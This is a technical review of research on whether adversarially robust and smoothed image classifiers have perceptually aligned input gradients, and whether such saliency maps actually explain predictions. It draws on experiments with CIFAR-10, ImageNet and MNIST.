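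Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tested whether smoothed networks have perceptually aligned gradients, meaning gradients in which people recognise features of a class. They started from a photograph, chose a different class, and repeatedly changed the pixels in the direction that raised that class's score. At each step they averaged the gradient over 20 noisy copies of the image. They did not look at single saliency maps.

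With an ordinary ImageNet network, this procedure only added what looked like noise. With a smoothed ResNet-50 (σ = 0.5), recognisable features of the chosen class appeared, as they did with an adversarially trained network. Starting from random blurry patterns, the procedure produced pictures that resembled the requested class but often lacked overall coherence. For example, one picture of a solar dish contained several overlapping dishes. When σ was raised from 0.25 to 1, the procedure tended to produce one whole object instead of scattered parts.

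This is good evidence that recognisable gradients don't depend on adversarial training. But the evidence consists of pictures that the researchers judged by eye, without computing an alignment score or comparing them with the starting image. The pictures also show features of a class that isn't in the original photograph, and α doesn't measure such features.

Smoothing also both makes the classifier robust and removes noise from its gradient. The gradient of the averaged output is the average of the gradients at the noisy copies, and SmoothGrad uses this same averaging to clean up the saliency maps of ordinary networks. The experiment therefore can't show that the greater distance to the boundary produces the recognisable features.

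### Smoothness and the perpendicular to the boundary

Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, explain the alignment mainly by smoothness. "Normal" in the title refers to the normal vector, the direction perpendicular to a boundary. In a linear classifier with two classes, the saliency map always has this direction. In a ReLU network it may not, because the gradient at an image describes only the linear region around that image. If the nearest piece of boundary lies in another region, the saliency map can be perpendicular to a boundary that appears only when the local linear function is extended beyond its own region.

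How far the map can deviate depends on how fast it changes. Suppose that between two nearby points the saliency map never changes by more than λ times the distance between them. Let x′ be the closest boundary point to the image x, and n the perpendicular there. Wang and colleagues showed that

‖n − ∇Ψ(x)‖ ≤ λ · ‖x − x′‖

The last factor is the robustness ρ(x). If λ stays the same and the boundary moves five times further away, the permitted error in the saliency map grows fivefold. A robust network therefore has an accurate map in this sense only if its gradient also changes more slowly. Wang and colleagues relied on earlier findings that networks with robust predictions tend to have stable gradients. For a smoothed network with one layer, they also derived a bound on the difference that is proportional to 1/σ.

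They then compared the saliency map at an image with the gradient at the nearest boundary point that several attacks could find. The average distance between the two was 8.48 for an ordinary ImageNet network, 2.25 and 1.61 for networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks of 4/255 and 8/255, and 0.41 for one trained against Euclidean attacks of length 3.

These figures probably overstate the change in direction. Two vectors of length 1 are never more than 2 apart, so the value of 8.48 shows that the researchers did not scale the maps to length 1. Robust training tends to shorten gradients, and shorter vectors lie closer together even if the angle between them stays the same. Also, when a network has many classes, the perpendicular to the boundary between two classes is the difference of two logit gradients, but the experiment used only the gradient of the originally predicted class.

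The argument explains why a robust network's saliency map may contain more information about the nearby boundary, but not why the direction perpendicular to that boundary should look like anything a person would recognise.

### Changes that leave the set of realistic images

Most possible arrangements of pixels look like static. Researchers often model realistic images as lying on a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible images. Some small changes to a realistic image stay on this surface and produce another realistic image, but most leave it. In 2023, *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* proposed that a network's gradients look meaningful when the network is much less sensitive to changes that leave the surface than to changes along it. The paper calls this off-manifold robustness.

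The connection takes only a few steps. Split the gradient g at an image into a part along the surface, g_on, and a part at right angles to it, g_off. Now add a little random noise of equal strength in every direction. The output changes by approximately the inner product of the noise and the gradient, so its average squared change is proportional to ‖g‖². If the noise only leads off the surface, the average squared change is proportional to ‖g_off‖². Hence, for very small noise,

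(squared change from off-manifold noise) / (squared change from all noise) = ‖g_off‖² / ‖g‖²

A network is insensitive to off-manifold noise exactly when its gradient lies almost entirely along the surface. If the surface runs horizontally in the two-pixel example and the gradient is (4, 3), the off-manifold share of the gradient's squared length is 9/25, or 36%. This equivalence is close to an identity, like the equality of ρ and α in the linear case, but it concerns relative sensitivity to different directions and doesn't involve the distance to the boundary.

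The paper argues that robust training produces this imbalance, even though its penalties treat all directions alike, because a network needs some sensitivity along the surface to tell real images apart. Reducing that sensitivity raises the training loss. There are no training images off the surface, so reducing sensitivity there does not raise the loss. In a linear classifier with a penalty on large weights, the best weights are a weighted sum of the training images. This suggests why a robust gradient would have image-like features, though the researchers acknowledged that they had no rigorous proof for neural networks.

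They tested the idea with ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10, using several robust training objectives, including adversarial training, randomised smoothing and a penalty on gradient length closely related to double backpropagation. They varied the strength of each and repeated the training with ten random seeds. They used a separate autoencoder to estimate which directions run along the surface.

The researchers judged the gradients by comparing them with those of a diffusion model, a generative model that learns to remove noise from pictures. The model's correction to a noisy picture shows which changes would make it more probable. The researchers measured similarity with LPIPS, which is based on the internal responses of AlexNet and tends to agree with human judgements.

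As the strength of robust training increased, the networks passed through three regimes:

| Regime | Sensitivity to changes | Accuracy | Similarity to the diffusion model's gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | Higher off the surface than along it at first | High | Low but rising |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | Low off the surface, little changed along it | Still high | Highest |
| Excessive robustness | Falling along the surface as well | Drops steeply | Falling |

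The middle regime is named after the Bayes optimal classifier, the best possible classifier given full knowledge of the data. The peak appeared with every training objective. Similarity also rose with robustness on full-size ImageNet. On a version with small images, the most robust networks again lost both similarity and accuracy.

This result is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that greater distance from the boundary makes gradients more meaningful. A network can keep moving its boundary away from the images by ignoring differences that people use to tell classes apart. The result does not directly contradict the 2019 trend, because resemblance to a diffusion model's gradient is a different measure from α. The seven ImageNet networks of Etmann and colleagues may also all have been on the rising side of the peak.

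The 2023 paper adds that a meaningful gradient should follow only the changes that matter for the class, not, for example, changes to an irrelevant background. To test this, the researchers added a distracting letter "A" to MNIST images. An ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger in an adversarially trained network.

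All these measurements concern gradients at or near real images. In March 2026, Salvatore and colleagues examined the entire regions of input space that CIFAR-10 networks classify with high confidence. They found that the regions' main directions of variation match those of natural images only slightly better than chance. Even in the most robust networks, random samples from these regions looked like recognisable objects only for the few classes whose regions had the fewest dimensions.

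## Whether alignment brings robustness or better explanations

Robust networks tend to have better-aligned saliency maps. The 2019 study did not establish whether training a network to have aligned maps can make it robust, or whether a map that looks more like the image explains the prediction better. Later experiments found that some ways of training a network's gradients do make it robust. They also found that the maps of robust networks are better explanations by some measures and no better, or worse, by others.

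### Alignment without robustness

The 2019 theory gives limited support for training a network to align its saliency maps with input images. In a network without biases, raising the binarised alignment α† also raises the linearised distance to the decision boundary. However, most later methods train the gradients of single logits, and this result does not hold for those gradients.

*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) points out that adding the same function to every logit can give the logit gradients any structure without changing the loss or any prediction. Alignment measured on a single logit can therefore be manipulated. The earlier two-pixel network lost its alignment this way when its saliency map at the image (3, 4) became (4, −3) and α fell to zero. Adding 5‖x‖² to both logits adds 10x, or (30, 40), to both gradients. The map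 becomes (34, 37), and α rises to 4.98 out of a possible 5. This works at every image because the gradient of 5‖x‖² is always ten times the image.

A high α therefore cannot make a classifier robust by itself. Training for alignment may still help in practice if networks change their boundaries rather than take such shortcuts.

*Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) uses adversarially trained classifiers to guide image generation. It argues that their gradients resist arbitrary manipulation because the attacks used in training depend on those gradients. But the attacks follow the gradient of the loss, which doesn't change when the same function of the input is added to every logit. Such an addition can change the gradient of each logit, so the argument doesn't apply to the gradients of single logits.

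### A penalty that also shrinks the gradient

Etmann and colleagues ended their paper with a suggestion for training alignment directly, by adding this penalty to the loss:

λ (‖x‖² · ‖∇Ψ(x)‖² − ⟨x, ∇Ψ(x)⟩²)

The penalty is never negative, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. It is zero when the gradient is zero or points in the same or opposite direction as the image. For the image (3, 4) and the gradient (4, 3), the bracket is 625 − 576 = 49. Halving the gradient to (2, 1.5) reduces it to 12.25 without changing the angle or α.

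Training can therefore reduce the penalty by shrinking the gradient. If the gap between the logits stays the same, a smaller gradient also moves the decision boundary further from the input, which is how double backpropagation makes networks robust. Etmann and colleagues warned that this effect could be mistaken for a benefit of alignment and called for careful experiments, but they did not test the penalty themselves.

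Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, trained both the direction and the size of the gradient, but included controls that help separate their effects. Their loss rewarded a high cosine between the gradient of the correct class's logit and a target map, and penalised the length of that gradient. The target was a saliency map from an adversarially trained network, rather than the image itself. They averaged this map over 50 noisy copies of the image and set values close to its mean to zero.

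One control used the same target maps with their pixels randomly shuffled. Another used target maps from an ordinary network. A third, Jacobian regularisation, had no target and only penalised the size of all the logit gradients. The table gives the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 networks in per cent.

| Training | Unaltered images | Euclidean attack, length 80/255 | ℓ∞ attack, 8/255 per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
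| Ordinary | 95.00 | 11.84 | 0.01 |
| Jacobian regularisation | 85.41 | 58.96 | 2.51 |
| Targets from an ordinary network | 84.39 | 53.84 | 1.84 |
| Shuffled targets | 85.70 | 58.20 | 1.87 |
| Targets from a robust network | 85.69 | 63.71 | 14.25 |
| Adversarial training (Euclidean, 80/255) | 90.34 | 75.14 | 25.37 |

Under the Euclidean attack, shuffled targets produce about nine-tenths of the improvement, so most of it probably comes from shorter gradients. Under the ℓ∞ attack, nearly all of the improvement depends on a meaningful target. An experiment on MNIST supports the idea that a gradient's direction matters separately from its length. As Noack and colleagues shuffled more of the target's pixels, the networks became less robust even though their gradients became shorter. The researchers had tuned the strengths of the two terms for unshuffled targets from a robust network, which may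 have put the shuffled targets at a disadvantage.

The experiment doesn't show why the useful targets helped. They came from a network that was already robust, so they may have carried information about which features that network used. Noack and colleagues replied that their method does more than copy a robust model, because averaging over noise often improved the results. But the averaged maps still came from the robust network, and averaged maps from an ordinary network did worse than shuffled ones.

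### Training only the direction

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, removed the term for size and did not take their targets from a robust classifier. They trained networks on unaltered images with the loss

L + λ · Σ (1 − cos(∇Ψʲ(x), tʲ(x)))

The sum runs over all classes j, and tʲ(x) is a target direction for class j at the image x. The cosine does not depend on the gradients' lengths, so shrinking them does not improve this term, although they may still shrink during training. Adding a shared function to all logits does not help much either, because it adds the same vector to every class's gradient, while the target directions differ between classes.

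For their simplest targets, Ganz and colleagues used the direction r − x from the image x to a picture r representing each class. This picture was a single training image, the average of the class, or the image's nearest neighbour within the class. They used a diffusion model for more elaborate targets, taking the change that would make a noisy version of the image more probable as a member of the class and subtracting the change that would make it more probable as an image of any kind. By Bayes' rule, the difference is the direction in which the probability of the class rises fastest.

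They tested the networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that includes one needing no gradients, so misleading gradients are unlikely to explain the results. The results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, again in per cent, were:

| Training | Unaltered images | Euclidean attack, length 0.5 | ℓ∞ attack, 8/255 per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.61 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Single training image as target | 79.46 | 46.63 | 13.50 |
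| Class average as target | 81.41 | 47.25 | 11.24 |
| Nearest neighbour as target | 80.65 | 42.12 | 7.51 |
| Diffusion model as target | 78.56 | 55.39 | 23.97 |
| Adversarial training, Euclidean | 86.79 | 60.82 | 19.63 |
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ | 82.49 | 56.57 | 37.59 |

This is the best evidence that training a network's gradients can make it robust without adversarial examples. However, training with the diffusion targets lowers ordinary accuracy by 15 percentage points, compared with 7 for Euclidean adversarial training.

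How well the diffusion targets compare with adversarial training depends on the data and the type of network. On STL, which has only 5,000 training images, the diffusion targets gave 65.96% accuracy under the Euclidean attack, against 46.04% for Euclidean adversarial training. They also did better on CIFAR-10 with a vision transformer, a type of network that adversarial training from scratch handles poorly. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the two methods were nearly level, at 29.25% and 30.51%. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) calls the approach's benefits small on TinyImageNet, a larger and more varied dataset.

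Ganz and colleagues did not directly test the converse of the 2019 claim, because their targets point towards classes, including the image's own class, while α compares the saliency map with the image itself. Suppose the image is (3, 4) and the picture representing its class is (4, 3). The target is then (1, −1), and a gradient that matches it perfectly has an α of only 0.71, out of a possible 5. The targets are more like the direction to the nearest rival image. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues had found that alignment with that direction tracked robustness better than α did on MNIST. Like Kaur and colleagues, Ganz and colleagues judged perceptual alignment by following the gradient and looking at the resulting pictures.

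### Training the map to match its own image

*Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment* (Singh, Kumari and colleagues, 2019) came closer to the converse. Its loss rewards a network when the gradient of the correct class's logit has a higher cosine similarity with the image than the gradient of the highest logit among the other classes. The cosine keeps its sign, so the network is penalized if the correct class's gradient resembles a negative of the image. Comparing two classes also closes the loophole described above, because adding a large multiple of the image to both gradients brings both cosines close to 1 and leaves almost no difference between them to reward.

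On CIFAR-10 the resulting network classified 37.58% of images correctly under a 40-step gradient attack, compared with 0% for ordinary training and 44.07% for adversarial training. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 89.84%, higher than the 87.32% for adversarial training. On a dataset of flowers, the gap under attack was much wider, at 33.08% compared with 69.85% for adversarial training.

These figures do not isolate the effect of alignment either. At each step, the method searches for a small perturbation that makes the alignment worse, then trains the network both to classify the perturbed image and to align with it. This is a form of adversarial training with a different attack, which may account for some of the robustness.

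Singh and colleagues mainly wanted to keep explanations stable, since an attacker can change an ordinary network's map without changing its prediction. If the gradient at each nearby image stays close to that image, the gradients also stay close to one another. They cited the 2019 study as showing that the inner product of image and map is an upper bound on the distance to the decision boundary. The bound in that study's theorem is actually this product divided by the length of the map, plus error terms.

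Chan, Tay and colleagues (2019), in *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness*, cited the same bound as theoretical support, but raising an upper limit on robustness does not raise robustness itself. Their method trains a classifier so that a second network, the discriminator, has difficulty distinguishing the classifier's processed loss gradients from real training images. The discriminator is not given the image each gradient belongs to, so a gradient resembling a different training image would meet the training objective equally well.

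On MNIST, accuracy under a 40-step attack of 0.3 per pixel rose from 0% to 98.1%, close to the network's 98.8% accuracy on unaltered digits. But the attack follows the gradient that the method reshapes, so part of the improvement may come from making the gradient less useful to attackers rather than from making the network more robust.

### A copy of the image explains nothing

Adding 5‖x‖² to every logit also shows that alignment differs from explanation. The saliency map becomes a near-copy of the image, with almost the highest possible α, whatever the network bases its decision on. A person looking at the map would see the object clearly but learn nothing about why the network predicted that class. To find out whether the maps of robust networks explain more, researchers have to check them against something other than the image's appearance.

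In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) tested whether the pixels with the largest gradient values help identify the class. They ranked each image's pixels by the size of the gradient, blanked out all but the highest-ranked, and trained a new network on what was left. They then trained another network on images that kept only the lowest-ranked pixels. If the ranking is informative, the first network should be more accurate. A random ranking gives an average difference in accuracy of zero.

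For ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the difference was negative whenever less than 40% of the pixels were kept, meaning that the pixels with the largest gradients were less useful for classification than those with the smallest. For adversarially trained networks, the difference was positive and grew with the attack budget used in training. Small fully connected networks with ordinary training also passed the test on photographs of house numbers, but on pictures of clothing they did about as well as a random ranking.

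This test measures what a newly trained network can learn from the remaining pixels, which may differ from what the original network used. Shah and colleagues therefore built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which they knew which part of each image a network would use. Each image has two blocks, stacked in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a fixed pattern that carries no information about the class. Both ordinary and adversarially trained networks classified 99.99% of test images correctly, and blanking out the pattern changed almost none of their predictions.

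The ordinary networks' gradients nevertheless highlighted both blocks, while those of the robust networks highlighted only the digit. When the researchers always put the digit at the top, the ordinary networks' gradients highlighted only the digit too. They concluded that an ordinary network's gradient also highlights places where the informative feature appears in other images, and called this feature leakage. For a simplified dataset and a very wide network with one hidden layer, they proved that there is an optimal classifier whose gradient is equally large at every position where the feature could appear.

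Such a gradient can describe the network accurately, since drawing a digit in the empty block might well change the prediction, but it is a poor explanation of which part of this image decided the class.

In the simplified dataset, alignment and explanation improve together. The version that Shah and colleagues plotted has ten pixels, and only one of the first five is nonzero in any image. A gradient spread equally over those five has an absolute cosine of 0.45 with the image, compared with 1 for a gradient concentrated on the informative pixel. In BlockMNIST, alignment and explanation can conflict because the uninformative pattern is part of the image, so a map that correctly leaves it out cannot reach the highest possible α.

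### Finding the object in a photograph

The correct saliency map for a photograph is rarely known, so researchers often check whether a map highlights the object that gives the image its label. Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022), in *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, ran this check on 12 ImageNet networks with nine attribution methods. The networks were ordinary and adversarially trained versions of five architectures, plus two ResNet-50 networks trained on both real and adversarial images. They used 2,000 images in which the object filled at most half of the picture.

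In one test, a map passes if its highest-scoring pixel falls inside a box that people drew around the object. In a stricter test, a box drawn from the map must overlap enough with the human one. Robust networks did better on both tests with the three gradient-based methods, which included the plain gradient. Nourelahi and colleagues found no significant difference with the other six methods, which combine the signals in a network's last convolutional layer or measure how the output changes when parts of the image are hidden or blurred.

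The result suggests that adversarial training mainly makes the gradient easier to read and has less effect on which regions the network uses. Someone who only wants to locate the object may gain more from changing the attribution method than from changing the network. Averaged over ten networks, the plain gradient passed the stricter test on 47% of images, while Grad-CAM, a method based on the last convolutional layer, passed on 62%. Adversarial training also lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on unaltered images from 76% to 56%. Both tests are based on the assumption that the network should use the object, so they penalise a map that correctly shows reliance on the background.

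Two other tests, Deletion and Insertion, measure the network's output instead. Deletion blanks out pixels, starting with those the map ranks highest, and averages the probability of the class as it does so. A lower average is better, because removing important pixels should quickly reduce the probability. Insertion starts with a blank image and adds the highest-ranked pixels first, so a higher average is better.

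With all three groups of attribution methods, robust networks scored better on Deletion and ordinary networks scored better on Insertion. This is probably because robust networks are less confident, and has little to do with the maps. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 had an average probability of 0.56, against 0.89 for the ordinary one, and lower probabilities improve the Deletion score while worsening the Insertion score. Across networks, average confidence correlated at 0.88 with the average Deletion score. Nourelahi and colleagues advise against using either test to compare networks that differ in confidence, which rules out most comparisons between robust and ordinary networks.

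### Sparser maps, stability and human ratings

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (March 2026), Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi compared ordinary networks, adversarially trained networks, and adversarially trained networks with an extra layer that blurs the signals inside the network. They measured sparsity with the Gini index, which, like Hoyer sparsity, rises from 0 towards 1 as fewer pixels hold most of the map's total absolute value. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised the index for plain-gradient maps from 0.49 to 0.68.

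Adversarial training had mixed effects on the stability of the maps. When the researchers added noise to an image without changing the prediction, the maps of adversarially trained networks kept their structure better. However, output-side stability got worse. This is measured by comparing nearby images with the same prediction and taking the largest ratio of the relative change in the map to the change in the logits. A high ratio means that the map can change a lot while the logits hardly move. The ratio rose from 2.33 to 2.55 on CIFAR-10, and it also rose on the two other datasets.

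Part of this increase may come from the divisor, the change in the logits. Adversarial training makes a network's output less sensitive to small changes in the input, so the ratio can rise even if the map becomes steadier. If the relative change in the map falls from 0.20 to 0.15 while the change in the logits falls from 0.10 to 0.05, the ratio rises from 2 to 3. Blurring lowered the ratio substantially on pictures of clothing, but only from 2.55 to 2.54 on CIFAR-10.

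Bhusal and colleagues also tested faithfulness by removing the highest-ranked pixels and filling the gaps with estimates from neighbouring pixels, which distorts the image less than blanking them out. For plain-gradient maps, adversarial training changed this score very little. It went from 0.20 to 0.23 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.22 to 0.21 on the clothing pictures, and did not change on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The maps became sparser but not much better at identifying the pixels that drive the prediction.

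The researchers then asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate plain-gradient maps from all three kinds of network, without telling them which network produced each map. The images came from CIFAR-10 and the clothing dataset. Participants rated from 1 to 5 whether a map gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification.

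| Network | Sufficient information | Trust | Chosen as most comprehensible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.08 | 2.02 | 15% |
| Adversarially trained | 2.99 | 3.08 | 27% |
| Adversarially trained with blurring | 3.33 | 3.14 | 58% |

People clearly preferred the maps of the robust networks, though even the best ratings were slightly above the middle of the scale. The study did not test whether the maps helped anyone predict what a network would do or notice its mistakes. Greater trust was not obviously justified, since the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified about 80.5% of unaltered images correctly and the ordinary one about 90.9%. One participant praised a map from the network with blurring because it "better matches the object", but a map could match the object equally well and carry no information about the network's decision.
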